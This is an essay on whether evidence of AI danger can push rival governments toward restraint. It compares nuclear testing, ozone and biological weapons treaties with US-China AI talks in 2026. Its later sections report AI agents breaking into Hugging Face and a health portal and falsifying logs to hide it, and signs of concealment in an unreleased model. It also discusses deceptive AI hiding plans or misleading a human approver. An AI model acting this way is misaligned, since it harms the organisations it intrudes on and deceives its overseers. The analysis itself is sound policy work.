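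The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX reportedly measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The CORRTEX reading did not prove a violation, because the device could be wrong by about 30%. For the Soviet explosion on 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements.

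The experiment gave good evidence that distant instruments could estimate yields about as well as a cable beside the bomb, and it supported the view that the Soviets had kept to the limit. It did not settle which method to use. The White House announced that the tests had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, the cable method (Reagan Library, 1988). But CORRTEX could not help find a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand.

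In February 1990 the United States dropped its claim that violations were "likely" from a new report on Soviet compliance, and in September the Senate approved the 1974 treaty, with new verification procedures. This was a modest result after 16 years, since both countries had already been observing the limit. The United States also still intended to test. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House had said in another statement held by the Reagan Library that the country "must continue to test". In 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a global monitoring network, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

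Participants and analysts disagree about how much the experiment achieved. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits it with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was that Soviet and American nuclear physicists had met. Van der Vink and Paine call the long dispute over yields largely spurious. They argue that American officials who opposed a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They cite a former Pentagon official who said that some in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. Paine worked for the NRDC, which campaigned for a ban, so he was not neutral.

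These accounts are compatible. The experiment removed the stated objection to the treaty when relations had already improved and both leaders wanted agreements. It shows that joint measurement can help willing governments complete a deal, but it is much weaker evidence that measurement makes governments willing, as Shulman's argument requires.

### Why ozone was easier than climate

The ozone agreement is a better test of whether evidence of danger can change what governments want. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to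 halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. Two weeks later, results from aircraft flown into the ozone hole showed that ozone was low where a form of chlorine was high. In 1988 a scientific panel linked the hole to CFCs and found smaller losses over the northern hemisphere. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, then said it would stop making them. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 wealthy countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The measurements therefore had a clearer effect on the later tightening than on the original agreement.

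Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the original Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that delegates deliberately set it aside because its cause was unknown. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* that the hole affected the talks anyway by making people less willing to wait for proof.

Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, put more weight on costs and incentives in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The American government had estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The benefits would have far exceeded the cost even if no other country had cut CFCs. In the payoff example's terms, the United States preferred care whatever others did, so it didn't have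 to trust anyone. The protocol gave other countries reasons to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and from 1990 by helping poorer countries pay for substitutes.

An international scientific panel has regularly assessed the evidence on climate change since 1990, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Lack of evidence isn't the main obstacle to cutting emissions, and neither is secret cheating, since countries can estimate each other's emissions reasonably well from fuel use.

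Barrett's explanation is that cutting emissions cost far more than replacing CFCs, because fossil fuels powered most of the economy. A country that cut its emissions paid the full cost, while the benefit was spread across the world and over many decades. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did little to change this because it had no effective penalty for countries that stayed out or failed to comply. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

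Incentives may be only part of the explanation. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that a small group of scientists, often working with industry or conservative think tanks, kept the public unsure about a question researchers had largely settled. But people with money at stake had more reason to spread and believe such doubts, so the two explanations overlap.

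AI looks more like climate than ozone in what governments would have to give up. They expect enormous economic and military gains from AI and have no harmless substitute with the same benefits. But a government threatened by its own AI would bear much of the harm itself, and soon. Shulman's comparison with climate science is a warning that governments may act slowly, but it doesn't show that they would be equally slow to respond to a plot against them.

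### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when an agreement lacks evidence of compliance. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and few governments disputed that such weapons were dangerous. The convention banned them but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

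In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Some former Soviet participants have said they assumed that the Americans were also violating the ban on biological weapons. Agreement about the danger hadn't removed the incentive to cheat, and without inspections each side could believe that the other was cheating.

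Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It said the inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Other countries can detect an underground explosion or CFC emissions without the cooperation of the government responsible, because seismic waves and gases cross borders. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China without inspecting factories there. An AI's goals produce no signal that can be detected from abroad, so a foreign government would need access to the model, or to someone who had that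 access.

Seismologists could also calibrate their instruments, because they knew what a nuclear explosion was and governments could set one off and announce its yield. A calibration explosion is the same kind of event as the tests it helps to measure. The closest equivalent for AI is a model organism, an AI with a deliberately planted goal, but that goal may differ from one that arises by accident. To hide a nuclear test, a government could try to muffle the bomb in a cavity, but that required large engineering works. A deceptive AI might hide its own plans without any government's help.

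Shulman hopes to convince governments with evidence of what an AI intends, before it does any harm. The closest precedents are fallout and the ozone hole, where people could measure harm that had already begun. None of these cases shows rivals reaching an agreement based on evidence of an intention that only specialists could detect.

AI's pace of change may be the hardest difference to overcome. Seismologists needed about a decade to reach the standard Washington wanted, and the basic physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same while they worked. A detector that works on this year's AI models may fail on next year's. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that rapid innovation and uncertainty about AI's military value make great powers reluctant to accept any limits. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore US-China verification, and they want the two countries to consider how to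 research verification methods that both can trust. That work would have to move faster than earlier efforts did. The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from agreement to the second explosion, and in that time an AI company can replace the model that the inspectors agreed to test.

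## How have Washington and Beijing responded to evidence of AI danger?

Washington and Beijing began discussing AI well before anyone could reliably detect dangerous planning. Their record since 2023 only partly tests Shulman's argument, because nobody has shown either government an AI with a hidden plan to seize power. But both have had to decide how to respond to other evidence of danger.

### Talks before there was much evidence

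In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The evidence then was mostly expert argument, which officials in both capitals could read for themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and the two sides agreed to further talks.

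Those talks took place in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly, with the Chinese delegates treating runaway AI as a theoretical problem. Jake Sullivan thought Beijing saw a trap in any American proposal for limits. He also says Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with human-level AI, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. If this simpler explanation is right, more trust would not have made the talks succeed, because China saw little danger to cooperate against.

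In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no new evidence to agree on this. Presumably neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine, whatever the other did, so neither had to trust the other or give anything up. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found the administration uninterested.

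### The alarm over Mythos Preview

Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it could break into computer systems. Anthropic briefed American officials and let selected organisations use the model for defence. Beijing had no such access and had to rely on what others reported.

Even so, the Los Angeles Times found that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This was a sharp change. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Chow reports that the two governments agreed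 at the summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

Beijing took Mythos, an American model, very seriously even though it could not examine it. A government can still learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability from the flaws it finds or the damage it could do, and Anthropic was giving up sales by holding Mythos back. Chinese engineers also follow American AI closely. Daniel Remler, who attended the 2024 talks, said many of them were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Beijing also had reason to worry about such a tool in American hands even if it was perfectly obedient.

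Anthropic's system card described signs of concealment in the internals of early versions of Mythos, which is much closer to the evidence Shulman had in mind. These findings don't seem to have influenced the diplomacy, since the reporting on the summit attributes the alarm to what the model could do.

The alarm did not end suspicion either. A month before the summit, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to reproduce the abilities of American models cheaply through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns.

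### The attack on Hugging Face

Both governments got a different kind of evidence in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

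The victims of these attacks were outside OpenAI and had their own records, so nobody had to rely on an American government report to learn what had happened. Officials in Washington and Beijing could read the same public accounts, which made the attacks nearly common knowledge. The attacks were also evidence about how AI systems behave, whereas the Mythos alarm had mostly been about what a model could do if somebody told it to. Agents that falsify logs are trying to deceive the people responsible for them, but the attacks didn't show that the agents had any lasting aim of overpowering those people.

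In May, before the attack, the two governments had agreed to talk, but the attack may have made the subject more important to them. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The attack also raised a practical problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

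### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under their trade consultation mechanism.

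At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue".

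"Super intelligence" is Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary program. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. Beijing's announcement did not use it, a small example of why Liu Chong wants a common language for AI risk.

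According to War on the Rocks, the agreement has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The governments also hadn't said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included unexpected behaviour during AI research. Only her definition would clearly cover the discovery in Shulman's example, because a model waiting for a chance to take over hasn't yet harmed anybody.

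### From New York to Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to keep human judgement in command of the technology and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. An exchange about testing would be a first step towards risk verification, although each country could describe its methods without showing the other any results.

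Two days later, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions. The new rules limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies had been able to rent in foreign data centres. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* connects the rules to allegations that Nvidia chips were smuggled into China, and adds that the rules have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models.

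The restrictions could also make a future agreement harder to verify. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Inspectors would need more help from Beijing to track these chips from the factory.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that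 the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

The Czech article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might approve a whole operation once or have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human veto would protect against some mistakes, but a deceptive AI could mislead the person whose approval it needed.

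Trump voiced both support for AI safety regulation and reservations about it. According to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times article *Bessent*, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

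Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead because Chinese models were dangerous. He claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". This was wrong, since agents from the American company OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. The security company CrowdStrike did report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. But those were cases of misuse by people, whereas OpenAI's agents chose a target nobody had given them. Both countries share the problem, but Bessent blamed it on Chinese models and treated it as a reason to race.

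Beijing has shown no more interest than Washington in slowing down. China's latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and state newspapers dismissed the September appeal by Amodei and others as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The dialogue has nominally continued since Shenzhen. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a second round for 27 November, but no account of that round seems to have appeared by early December. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised American export controls as a "technological iron curtain".

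### How Beijing has handled its own models

As part of its response to the danger, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, explains that the draft would ban exports of 6 of them, including AI designed to attack critical infrastructure or military systems, and restrict the other 17. A model's core technology, including its weights, could need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or met a test for being among the world's most advanced.

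Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models before releasing them. Alibaba introduced its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, expects models to become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

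These precautions are sensible, but they may make Chinese models harder for foreigners to check. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft rules don't cover access through an application programming interface (API). Through an API, a foreign researcher can send a model questions and read its answers but can't see its internals. American companies already limit most outsiders to this kind of access. If China's leading developers do the same, researchers in the two countries will have fewer advanced models to examine together. The draft does propose automatic licences for open-source releases, so the weights of many Chinese models may remain available.

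### Why did they start talking?

The timing suggests that fear of AI led the Trump administration to discuss an emergency channel. It had shown little interest in Sullivan's dialogue until Mythos appeared, and the discussions began within weeks. Officials mainly feared hacking and accidents, and an emergency channel is a natural response to those fears. Their fear doesn't seem to have made either government willing to limit its most advanced models.

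Trade diplomacy explains much of the setting of the first AI dialogue, which a Treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade led at the eighth round of trade consultations. Beijing also wanted good relations with Trump for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". But trade can't easily explain why the governments added AI to the agenda when they did, since the first seven rounds included no AI dialogue. And if they had merely wanted an easy agreement, they had better choices, such as farm trade, which the consultant George Chen considered much easier to advance than AI (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

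Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks. Anthropic has similarly argued that talks go best when America has a large lead. But Mythos frightened officials and also showed how far ahead American developers were, so the record can't show whether fear or confidence explains the change in policy after its release. Confidence also seems to have made Washington willing to talk, but not to give up any of its lead.

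Trump and Xi had personal reasons to make their meetings look successful. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and a farm deal could help him in agricultural states. Xi broke with custom to greet Trump at the airport. Personal warmth may explain why they announced an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen, but it doesn't explain the agreement on nuclear weapons, which Xi reached with a different president.

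Most plausibly, fear put AI on the agenda, trade talks provided a place to discuss it, and confidence and personal rapport made agreement easier. This gives some support to Shulman, since evidence of danger did get the attention of two governments that had been ignoring the subject or treating it as theoretical.

The record gives less support to his larger claim that such evidence would lead governments to restrain themselves. Two governments that are determined to race still have a reason to set up a hotline, because neither wants to start a war by mistaking a runaway agent for an attack. A hotline would be worth having even in the earlier payoff example with a 10% risk of catastrophe, where racing alone was better than mutual care. Setting one up therefore doesn't show that either government now prefers mutual restraint. To show that, a government would have to accept some limit on its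 own AI development, and neither has.

### Is a channel worth having?

War on the Rocks calls the arrangement a *confidence-building measure*, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures don't prevent aggression, but once two governments have agreed on what counts as normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as a warning. The measures are easy to abandon, however, and negotiating them can become an end in itself.

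Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, is more doubtful. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expects that meetings between the leaders will not substantively change relations.

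These views are compatible. McGuire agrees that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, and supporters of the channel don't expect much more for now. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit", and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire and the supporters differ mainly on whether dialogue can lead to anything bigger. Sisson thinks it could provide a foundation for future cooperation, while McGuire's view implies that little more would follow unless the competition changes.

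Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a useful test of who is right, because companies in either country would have to do little for their governments to alert each other to an accident, whereas a shared testing requirement could delay a valuable product.

### What the companies haven't told them

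Each government has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo recommends would help, though he says the governments would probably also need technical staff to handle the reports. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects the sensitive information sent through it.

China has begun to collect some of this information. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the technologies in the draft, for example by licensing a model's weights to a foreign firm. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the rule is meant to monitor such exports and guard against risks. But it doesn't require a company to register if it uses a dangerous model only inside China. Officials also learn from registration where a technology is going, but very little about what the company found when it tested the model.

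In the United States, Anthropic has worked with the government to let selected groups test the hacking abilities of its most advanced systems. This tells Washington more about what those systems can do than about whether they might turn against their operators. The government learned about some of the summer's incidents because AI companies reported them, and an attack on another organisation is hard to keep quiet anyway. A company can more easily conceal an agent it stopped in time or a worrying reading from an unreleased model.

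Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other about a hidden plan only if the developer had looked for one and told its government what it found. If "incident" were defined by damage, the developer might conclude that it didn't have to report a plan that had not yet caused any.
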